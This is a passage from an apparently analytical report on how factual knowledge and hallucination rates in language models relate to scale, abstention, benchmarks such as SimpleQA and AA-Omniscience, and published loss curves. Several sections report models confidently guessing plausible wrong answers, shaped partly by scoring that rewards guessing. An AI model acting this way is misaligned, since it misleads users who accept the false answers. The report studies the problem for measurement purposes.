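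Some of the forgotten facts had left traces in the parameters. When the model had been trained on repeated statements of a fact but could no longer answer any question about it, the statement typically kept 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained in training. This is consistent with a model losing access to a fact without losing the fact completely, although the researchers did not show that the model could recover the answers.

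These results come from further training on one fact at a time, so the forgetting rates probably do not apply to pretraining, which mixes many facts. Repeating one sentence also changed the parameters more than training on varied examples, which may explain part of the difference in forgetting. The benefit of variety is more likely to apply to pretraining, since Lin and colleagues also found that a model learned more from rewritten Wikipedia pages than from repeated copies. Forecasters who count exposures to a fact should therefore give identical copies of a sentence less weight than independent descriptions.

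### Searching the training data at test time

Fang and colleagues estimated how much useful information pretraining leaves unused. They trained models at five compute budgets, then let each model search the same collections of text while answering MMLU questions. They fitted a curve relating compute to the scores without search, and used it to estimate how much compute a model would need to reach each search-assisted score without searching.

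Their largest model used 7.34 × 10^23 FLOP and scored 76.3 percent without search and 81.9 percent with it. According to the curve, reaching 81.9 percent without search would take 2.11 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.88 times as much compute. The average over the five models was 4.86:

| Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU without search (percent) | MMLU with search (percent) | Published compute multiple | Multiple with both scores read off the curve |
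|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.64 × 10^21 | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.28 | 7.8 |
| 1.90 × 10^22 | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.17 | 4.9 |
| 7.04 × 10^22 | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.74 | 4.3 |
| 1.74 × 10^23 | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.23 | 4.0 |
| 7.34 × 10^23 | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.88 | 3.9 |

The last column uses the fitted curve to convert the scores with and without search into compute. By this measure, the benefit of search declines with scale but levels off at about four times the compute. The published multiples suggest that search is much less valuable for the largest model, but that model scored 1.4 points below the curve without search, which lowers its multiple.

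Search supplies a fact whether or not the model has stored it, so the multiple does not directly measure recall failures. MMLU also tests reasoning, and the average multiple was higher for science and mathematics (6.2) than for the humanities (2.5). Some of the benefit may therefore come from explanations that help a model work through a problem. Removing documents that overlapped with the test questions hardly changed the MMLU results, so copies of the questions in the training text do not explain most of the gain.

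Search made a much larger difference on obscure facts. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on a different collection of text, answered 1.5 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly without search and 74.0 percent with it. Ordinary training text evidently contains the answers to most of these questions, even though a small model recalls very few of them.

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) separates the benefit of seeing familiar text again from the benefit of new information. For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, searching documents from the training data gave 72 to 92 percent of the typical gain from searching documents the models had never seen. The extra benefit of new documents was largest for models with little training and generally approached zero as training tokens per parameter increased.

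## Telling more knowledge from fewer false answers

A model can answer "I don't know" whether it never stored a fact or merely fails to recall it. Researchers call this abstention. A model that abstains more often makes fewer false statements without having learned anything, while one that has learned many new facts can make as many false statements as before if it also guesses more.

### Equal accuracy, different numbers of false answers

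Suppose two invented models each answer the same 1,000 questions, and the developer then trains the one that guesses more:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy (percent) | Hallucination rate (percent) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 400 | 120 | 480 | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| Guessing model | 400 | 480 | 120 | 40 | 80 | −8 |
| Guessing model after more training | 500 | 480 | 20 | 50 | 96 | 2 |

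Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it states something false. For the cautious model, that is 120 out of 600. The net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong answers per 100 questions, with abstentions counting as zero.

The cautious and guessing models have the same accuracy, but the guessing model gives four times as many false answers. With further training, it gives 100 more correct answers and still gives 480 false ones. Its hallucination rate rises anyway, because those 480 are now a larger share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

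With accuracy A and hallucination rate H written as fractions, the three measures are related by

net score = 100 × [A − H × (1 − A)]

If a model learns new facts but keeps guessing on the same share of the questions it cannot answer, its hallucination rate, H, does not change. At a rate of 50 percent, for example, raising accuracy from 40 to 60 percent cuts wrong answers from 30 to 20 percent of all questions. H therefore mostly measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer.

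### Larger models and false answers, 2021 to 2024

The best-known early evidence that larger models give more false answers came from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). Its 817 questions invite answers based on common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The largest models were generally the least truthful. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17 percent less truthful than a related model with 125 million. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people.

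TruthfulQA counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed. Small models often gave uninformative answers, which raised their truthfulness scores without showing that they knew more. Larger models had learned what people commonly write about the subjects in the questions and repeated it, including the false parts. Lin, Hilton and Evans had also dropped questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, which lowered that model's score, but larger models were also less truthful in other model families.

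Later training largely overturned this result. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without example questions, Chinchilla scored 43.6 percent and Gopher 29.5 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues took this as a sign that predicting the pretraining text better could bring large gains on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA after pretraining, but much better after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

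Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked at abstention more directly in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They classed each response as correct, wrong or avoidant, counting it as avoidant if the model declined to answer or strayed from the question.

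Larger models and those with more training to follow instructions gave more correct answers. But they avoided far fewer questions, and often gave plausible wrong answers to ones an earlier model would have avoided. They made some errors even on easy questions, and people who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones.

Only part of this experiment tested factual knowledge. Some of the early avoidance was a failure to respond to the question at all, so the drop in avoidance partly reflects better fluency. The trend has also not continued in all newer models. Some of the strongest models of 2026 decline most of the questions they cannot answer.

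### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for false answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, and text about a person may include a birthday. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not stored the date can only produce a plausible one, which will almost always be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on such errors from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, which statisticians commonly use to estimate how many facts the text is missing. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. More text does not necessarily lower this limit, because it repeats some rare facts but also adds new ones that appear only once.

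Post-training could teach the model to abstain instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often teaches the model to guess, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is 10 percent sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Developers who choose training methods by their test scores will tend to get models that guess.

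OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24 percent of the questions correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined 52 percent. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a fraction t sure, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

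p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than the confidence threshold, t. A threshold of 50 percent requires a deduction of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75 percent a deduction of 3, and 90 percent a deduction of 9.

Wei Xing (2025) objects in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that users would abandon a chatbot that often declined to answer. Developers would then have a reason to reward guessing even if tests penalized it. A penalty also works only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. Test scores cannot be the only cause of hallucination, because developers who compete on the same tests have released models with very different hallucination rates. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model can avoid errors by abstaining, so the lower limit on errors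 does not constrain these models.

### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a closed-book test that penalizes wrong answers. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and science, engineering and mathematics.

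A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or depended too much on one source. For example, it removed a question about when the documentation for Python 3.13 last changed. To make sure the questions were hard enough, Jackson and colleagues also tried them on models from several developers.

The prompt asks for only the answer and tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than being wrong. Another model then grades the response. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partly correct, "28.0" as wrong, and an admission of uncertainty as not attempted.

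With c correct, p partly correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the scores are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Deducting one point for a wrong answer corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50 percent in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. But the prompt does not give the size of the penalty, so a model has no stated threshold for deciding whether to answer.

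A model that declined every question would get a net score of 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in the first results. Even the most cautious model attempted 42 percent of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65 percent. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. Answering would then raise a model's expected score whenever it was more than one-third sure.

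The questions are all in English, and many come from American and British sources, so the scores may not reflect knowledge of other countries. Using GPT-5 to write the questions could also favour OpenAI's models.

### Accuracy, hallucination rate and model size

The first results include a real pair of models with equal accuracy. The hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that announced the test, and scores marked "about" follow from the formula that relates the three measures:

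| Model | Accuracy (percent) | Hallucination rate (percent) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high thinking setting) | 39 | 81 | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 48 | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | about −6 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 gave about the same number of correct answers, but their net scores differ by about 10 points because GPT-5 guessed more. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, had a better net score than GPT-5 even though it was less than half as accurate.

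Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly increased with total parameters among open-weight models, consistent with Bojie Li's results on a different set of questions. The most accurate open models at launch were Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1, both very large. Artificial Analysis suggests that size may also explain Grok 4's lead in accuracy, since Elon Musk had said it has 3 trillion parameters.

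The hallucination rate did not fall consistently with size. Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate, 51 percent, was among the lowest. Nemotron Nano 9B V2, an Nvidia model with 9 billion parameters, had a better net score than other models of similar or greater size. A plausible reason is that the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store, while post-training largely determines whether it guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

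The models in this comparison come from many developers, who use different training text and post-training methods, so size could still affect the hallucination rate when everything else stays the same. But a planned model's size alone gives a forecaster some basis for predicting its accuracy and almost none for predicting its hallucination rate.

### Version 1.1

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 of the test on October 27, 2026, with 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had made public and those that had become too easy, added new questions, and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Net scores fell by a mean of 2 points and a median of 0.6. Net scores on a new public set of questions closely match those on the private questions, with a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models.

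Despite the small average change, Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. For example, the hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 15 percent on the original test to 4 percent on version 1.1, while its accuracy only changed from 50 to 48 percent. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra hardly changed, from 51 to 50 percent.

Errors in the original answer key may explain much of this difference. A cautious model gives few wrong answers, so correct answers marked wrong can make up a large share of its apparent errors. Argon's answers were marked wrong on about 7.5 percent of the original questions and about 2 percent of those in version 1.1. Artificial Analysis also changed the model that grades the answers, which may have contributed.

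The leading models on version 1.1 in late October had very different combinations of knowledge and caution. Most of these figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the test, and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026):

| Model | Accuracy (percent) | Hallucination rate (percent) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11 | 54 |
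| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | 50 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | about 69 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4 | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same net score, so a forecaster who saw only that score could not tell that the models differed. Fable answered 20 percentage points more of the questions correctly, but it also gave wrong answers to about 22 percent of all questions, roughly ten times Argon's share.

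In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy on version 1.1. But GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate was 59 percent, 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

### How accuracy and hallucination rate changed between models

Comparing each model with its predecessor on the same version of the test shows that the two measures can move together or in opposite directions:

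| Older and newer model | Version | Accuracy (percent) | Hallucination rate (percent) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 59 to 63 | 92 to 51 | about 21 to 43 |
| GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | about 54 to about 62 | 60 to 54 | about 27 to 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 55 to 50 | about 49 to 15 | 33 to 42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 48 to 58 | 4 to 11 | 46 to 54 |

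Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was a little over half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but its accuracy was only 4 points higher. If accuracy had risen by that much and the hallucination rate had stayed the same, the net score would have reached only about 29. Roughly two-thirds of the 22-point improvement in net score therefore came from guessing less.

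The change from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to Gemini 4 Argon is the clearest case of fewer false answers without more measured knowledge. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Argon's accuracy was 5 points lower than its predecessor's, but its net score was 9 points higher. Argon's accuracy was also 13 points lower than GPT-6 Astra's, but its net score was within a point of Astra's.

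Argon may not have less factual knowledge than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Leaving aside partly correct answers, the older model answered about 77 percent of the questions and Argon about 57 percent. If Argon would have been right on a quarter of the additional 20 percent of questions it left unanswered, its more frequent abstention explains the whole 5-point fall in accuracy. Accuracy is a better measure of knowledge than the hallucination rate, but a large change in how often a model abstains can distort it too.

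GPT-6.1 Sol improved on both measures. It replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), so a new pretraining run probably doesn't explain its 8-point gain in accuracy. It also generated about 10 to 30 percent more text per task, and longer thinking or better post-training may have helped it recall facts it had already stored.

Gemini 4 Carbon resembles the guessing model after more training. Its share of correct answers was 10 percentage points higher than Argon's, but its wrong answers rose from about 2 to about 5 percent of all questions. Someone who judged knowledge by hallucination rate would have concluded that Carbon had learned less than Argon.

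### Forecasting the two measures separately

Artificial Analysis also weights accuracy and hallucination separately in its Intelligence Index, an overall score for AI models. Accuracy on the test counts for 10 percent of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5 percent. A forecaster should likewise predict the two separately, then calculate the net score.

The accuracy forecast can start from the planned model's parameters and training text, using earlier models tested on the same version with similar thinking settings. The developer's recent models and any announced changes in post-training are a better guide to the hallucination rate than compute is, but the forecast range should be wide. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's largest models fell from 92 to 51 percent in a single generation on the original test, then rose from 50 to 59 percent on version 1.1.

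Suppose the forecast accuracy is 60 percent and the hallucination rate could be anywhere from 10 to 60 percent. Even if the accuracy forecast is exactly right, the net score could be anywhere from 56 down to 36. With the hallucination rate fixed at 30 percent, a 5-point error in accuracy changes the net score by only 6.5 points.

A lower hallucination rate alone is not evidence that extra compute has added facts to a model. To check, a tester can ask the new model and an older one the same questions and require an answer to every one. If they get about the same number right, the new model probably has a lower rate just because it declines to answer more often. If the new model gets more right, it can produce more facts, although better recall may explain part of the gain.

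## Checking the forecast against released models, 2020 to 2026

Released models span a much wider range of size and compute than the small models researchers train for experiments, so they are a demanding test of any forecast, but they are poorly documented. In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's size, training tokens and closed-book scores. Its 2023 GPT-4 report gave neither size nor compute, and most leading developers have since kept both secret. The evidence therefore consists of scores for closed models of unknown size and a smaller set of open-weight models with published sizes.

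### Scores by release

This table gives the percentage of questions that closed models answered correctly without search:

| Model | Released | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 38.2 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 47 | |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 15 | |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 43.6 | |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 62.5 | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 49 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 26.9 | 28.1 |
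| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5 (with thinking) | August 2025 | 55 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | | 29.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | | 34.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | | 68.7 |

The SimpleQA scores are the ones OpenAI, xAI and Google reported for their own models in launch announcements and technical reports. The SimpleQA Verified column, including the scores of Google's competitors, comes from Google's launch tables for the Gemini 3 models.

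Newer models did not always score higher than older ones. GPT-4.5 scored higher in February 2025 than GPT-5 did six months later, and o3-mini scored less than half as much as the older GPT-4o. Small models such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse than large models from the same developer, until Gemini 3 Flash came within 4 points of Gemini 3 Pro.

Differences of a few points mean little here. OpenAI reported 49 percent for o3 at its launch and 54 percent in the GPT-5 system card. GPT-4o's reported score rose from 38 to 44 percent between similar documents. A newer version of GPT-4o explains some of its increase, and changes in prompts or grading may explain the rest. The low scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 may reflect frequent abstention as well as missing facts.

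OpenAI's later documents do not continue the SimpleQA series. The hallucinations chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers only cases that users had flagged. AA-Omniscience accuracy is a better guide to the factual knowledge of 2026 models than that chapter, but its scores cannot extend a SimpleQA curve.

### Compute and size in open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models usually publish the number of parameters and often the number of training tokens, so anyone can estimate pretraining compute with the formula 6 × N × D, counting only active parameters:

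| Model | Released | Total parameters (active) | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | SimpleQA (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | 9.1 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | 9.8 trillion | 8.2 × 10^23 | 3.0 |
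| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 24.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | 10.0 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 31.0 |

Total parameter count predicts these scores much better than compute does. Its rank correlation with score is 0.93, compared with 0.54 for compute. Llama 3.1 405B used more than 11 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but scored almost 8 points lower. Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 used similar amounts of compute, but their scores rise with total parameter count, from 10 to 31 percent.

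Seven models from six developers are too few to measure the effect precisely, and the two largest are also among the newer ones. But the result agrees with Bojie Li's much larger comparison, which used different questions. A forecast based only on compute would have ranked Llama 3.1 405B first, but it came third.

### Estimates for closed models

Outsiders usually estimate a closed model's compute from the hardware that trained it:

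C = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach. For example, suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, training takes 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The result would be 2.3 × 10^26 at 30 percent and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50 percent. The number of chips and the length of the run are often guesses too, so such an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

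Three estimates matter for the comparison with GPT-4.5:

| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 × 10^26 | Ten times GPT-4 |
| Grok 3 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |

The factor of ten is a rule of thumb from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. When GPT-4.5 was released, he wrote that each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute.

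### GPT-4.5 as a test case

GPT-4.5 is the nearest thing to a public experiment on pretraining compute. OpenAI made it with much more pretraining than its predecessors and did not train it to think before answering. Its training data also ended in October 2023, like GPT-4o's, so newer events cannot explain a difference between them. OpenAI's launch announcement compared it with GPT-4o, which does not think either, and with o3-mini, a small model trained to reason:

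| Test (percent correct) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15 |
| MMMLU (exam questions in several languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 gained 24 points on SimpleQA, 18 on GPQA and 27 on AIME, but only 4 on the multilingual exam and 7 on the programming test. More pretraining therefore helped with reasoning as well as facts. However, o3-mini outscored GPT-4.5 on all three tests that reward reasoning, including by 51 points in mathematics, while answering less than a quarter as many factual questions correctly.

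The same announcement reported that testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's 57 percent of the time for everyday queries and 63 percent for professional ones, where 50 percent would mean no difference. These ratings reflect accuracy as well as style, so they do not isolate fluency. Still, many everyday users would hardly have noticed a change that raised the share of obscure questions answered correctly from 38 to 62 percent. In this case more compute clearly added knowledge, and any gain in fluency was harder to see.

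Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's models by loss and by AECI, a general capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures, which can be set beside the SimpleQA scores:

| Model | Thinking | Loss | AECI | SimpleQA (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 | 38 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 | 47 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 | 49 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 | 62.5 |

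GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss and the highest SimpleQA score, but o1 and o3 scored higher on the capability index. Between GPT-4o and o3, reasoning training and thinking added 22 points on the index and 11 on SimpleQA, with almost no change in loss. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the index rose by only 10 points, but SimpleQA rose by 24. Pretraining seems to matter more for factual knowledge than for general capability, as we would expect if post-training mostly helps a model use facts it has already stored.

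Three things could make the gain from compute look larger than it was. The SimpleQA annotators mostly used versions of GPT-4 to filter for hard questions, which lowers the scores of similar models, and GPT-4o is more similar to those versions than GPT-4.5 is. GPT-4.5 was also probably much larger than GPT-4o, since OpenAI charged 30 times as much per input token for it. OpenAI may also have improved its training text between the two models.

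OpenAI's earlier models show that scores can rise without ten times the compute. GPT-4 Turbo answered 24 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 38 percent, although GPT-4o's loss was only about 0.006 lower than the original GPT-4's. Better data, better recall or a greater willingness to answer must account for much of the difference in scores.

By the estimates above, Grok 3, from another developer, used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4.5 but scored 19 points lower on SimpleQA. Even if both estimates are off by a factor of two, Grok 3 had far more compute than GPT-4, so a simple curve against compute would have predicted a higher score. GPT-4.5 shows that a large pretraining run can add a great deal of knowledge, but it does not establish a fixed gain in points for each tenfold increase in compute.

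### Small models that improved at mathematics

When a developer improves a small model's reasoning without making it much larger, its mathematics can improve more than its factual knowledge. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini is strong in mathematics, but in the original SimpleQA paper it answered 8.1 percent of questions correctly, compared with 8.6 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Because o1-mini declined more than a quarter of the questions, while GPT-4o-mini declined almost none, it was slightly more accurate when it did answer.

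Google's Gemma models allow a closer comparison, because two generations had a version with 27 billion parameters. Google trained the Gemma 2 version on 13 trillion tokens and the Gemma 3 version on 14 trillion. According to Google's report on Gemma 3, the score on MATH's competition problems rose from 55.6 to 89.0 percent, and the SimpleQA score rose from 9.2 to 10.0 percent.

Size, amount of training text and compute were all nearly the same, so the 33-point gain in mathematics came from better methods and data, which added less than 1 point in facts. This is only one pair, but it is consistent with Li's data, which show no trend over time at fixed size. The mathematics scores in announcements of new small models can therefore lead readers to greatly overestimate the models' factual knowledge. For example, Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on MATH but answered only 3 percent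 of SimpleQA questions correctly.

### OpenAI's loss record

The loss record that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published in November 2026 is unusual because it covers several generations of closed models on the same text. The graph plots loss against time. Raschka notes that a version plotted against training FLOP is still missing, so nobody outside OpenAI can use the record to fit a scaling law or check whether the loss of large models keeps falling with compute.

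The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) adds that OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8, and that a model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. As perplexities, these losses are:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token (percent) |
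|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42 |
| The model behind the mathematics results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47 |

The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities each model gave to the correct tokens. It rose by only about 10 percentage points from the model behind the first ChatGPT to one that solved open problems in mathematics. Small changes in this average can evidently accompany very large changes in what a model can do.

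Cotra and Denain estimated the sevenfold acceleration in February 2026 by fitting two connected straight lines to the losses of the released models, leaving out an unreleased internal one. They were writing for METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities.

The slower rate before that, 0.022 a year, is an average over very uneven progress. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which appeared in March 2023, roughly as much as the average rate would produce over the whole period before the break. Mowshowitz finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3. The record therefore looks more like an early drop, a long plateau with GPT-4.5 below it, and another steep drop than like slow, steady progress followed by fast progress.

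Under the Chinchilla law, each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so a constant rate of growth in compute would not produce this shape. A faster fall must come from faster growth in compute, better data or training methods, or a closer match between the training data and the text used to measure the loss. The record does not show which of these causes produced it.

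Measurement problems could also explain part of the graph's shape. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for it. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. Without a correction, this would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and exaggerate the plateau. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the graph's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI calls the amount of test text small.

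The test text is OpenAI's own source code, which matters more for factual knowledge than any of these problems. Predicting code requires some facts, such as the names of functions in a software library, but hardly any about award winners or rivers. A model trained on a larger share of code could achieve a much lower loss on this text without learning any more history or geography.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) provides some evidence that the choice of text matters less than it might. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the pretrained versions of 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. Among these models, the three measurements were strongly correlated, and the main result hardly depended on which one Ivanov used.

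That makes OpenAI's record more informative about its models' general ability to predict text, but most general text still doesn't state facts. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 shows how badly converting this loss to a knowledge score can fail. Between the two models, loss fell by 0.028 and the SimpleQA score rose by 24 points. A straight line through them would reach 100 percent at a loss of about 0.83, and OpenAI has already reached a loss below 0.8. The true curve must therefore bend, but the loss record doesn't show where.

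### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan responded in December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Pachocki had suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing limits on it.

The main drawback of using loss as a measure is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but oaoage put their AECI scores at 130, 133 and 140. Developers could also change the measured loss by setting up training or formatting the test differently. And a limit on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous than progress in pretraining.

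These objections concern general capability and safety, and only some apply to forecasts of factual knowledge. Reinforcement learning raises a capability index far more than the number of facts a model has stored, so leaving it out does less harm here. But it matters just as much here that data or formatting can change the loss, because a forecaster needs the loss to mean the same thing for every model on a curve. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their values.

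Ivanov estimated how much of the improvement in open-weight models is not explained by lower loss. A linear formula using loss and release date accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the Epoch Capabilities Index, another general measure. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their improvement (52 percent, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75) came from something other than better prediction. The 19 models span only 18 months, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

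### Whether knowledge sped up when loss did

If factual knowledge follows loss, the knowledge scores of OpenAI's models should have barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, and risen faster from early 2026. The scores fit this pattern loosely. In the GPT-5 system card, GPT-5 without thinking scored 46 percent on SimpleQA, only 2 points more than the version of GPT-4o current at the time. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39 percent for GPT-5 to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which came out 13 months later.

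The second gain is much larger, but the two tests use different scales, and the AA-Omniscience scores come from models with thinking turned on. Comparing the gains properly would require running GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the 2026 models on the same test with the same thinking setting. Until that is done, the claim that OpenAI's models began to gain factual knowledge faster in 2026 is plausible but unproven.

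General capability did not follow the loss closely. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and then stayed about constant. The increase came mostly from OpenAI, whose loss was then on its plateau. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Epoch AI also links the acceleration to reasoning models, though one of its four measures, based on programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

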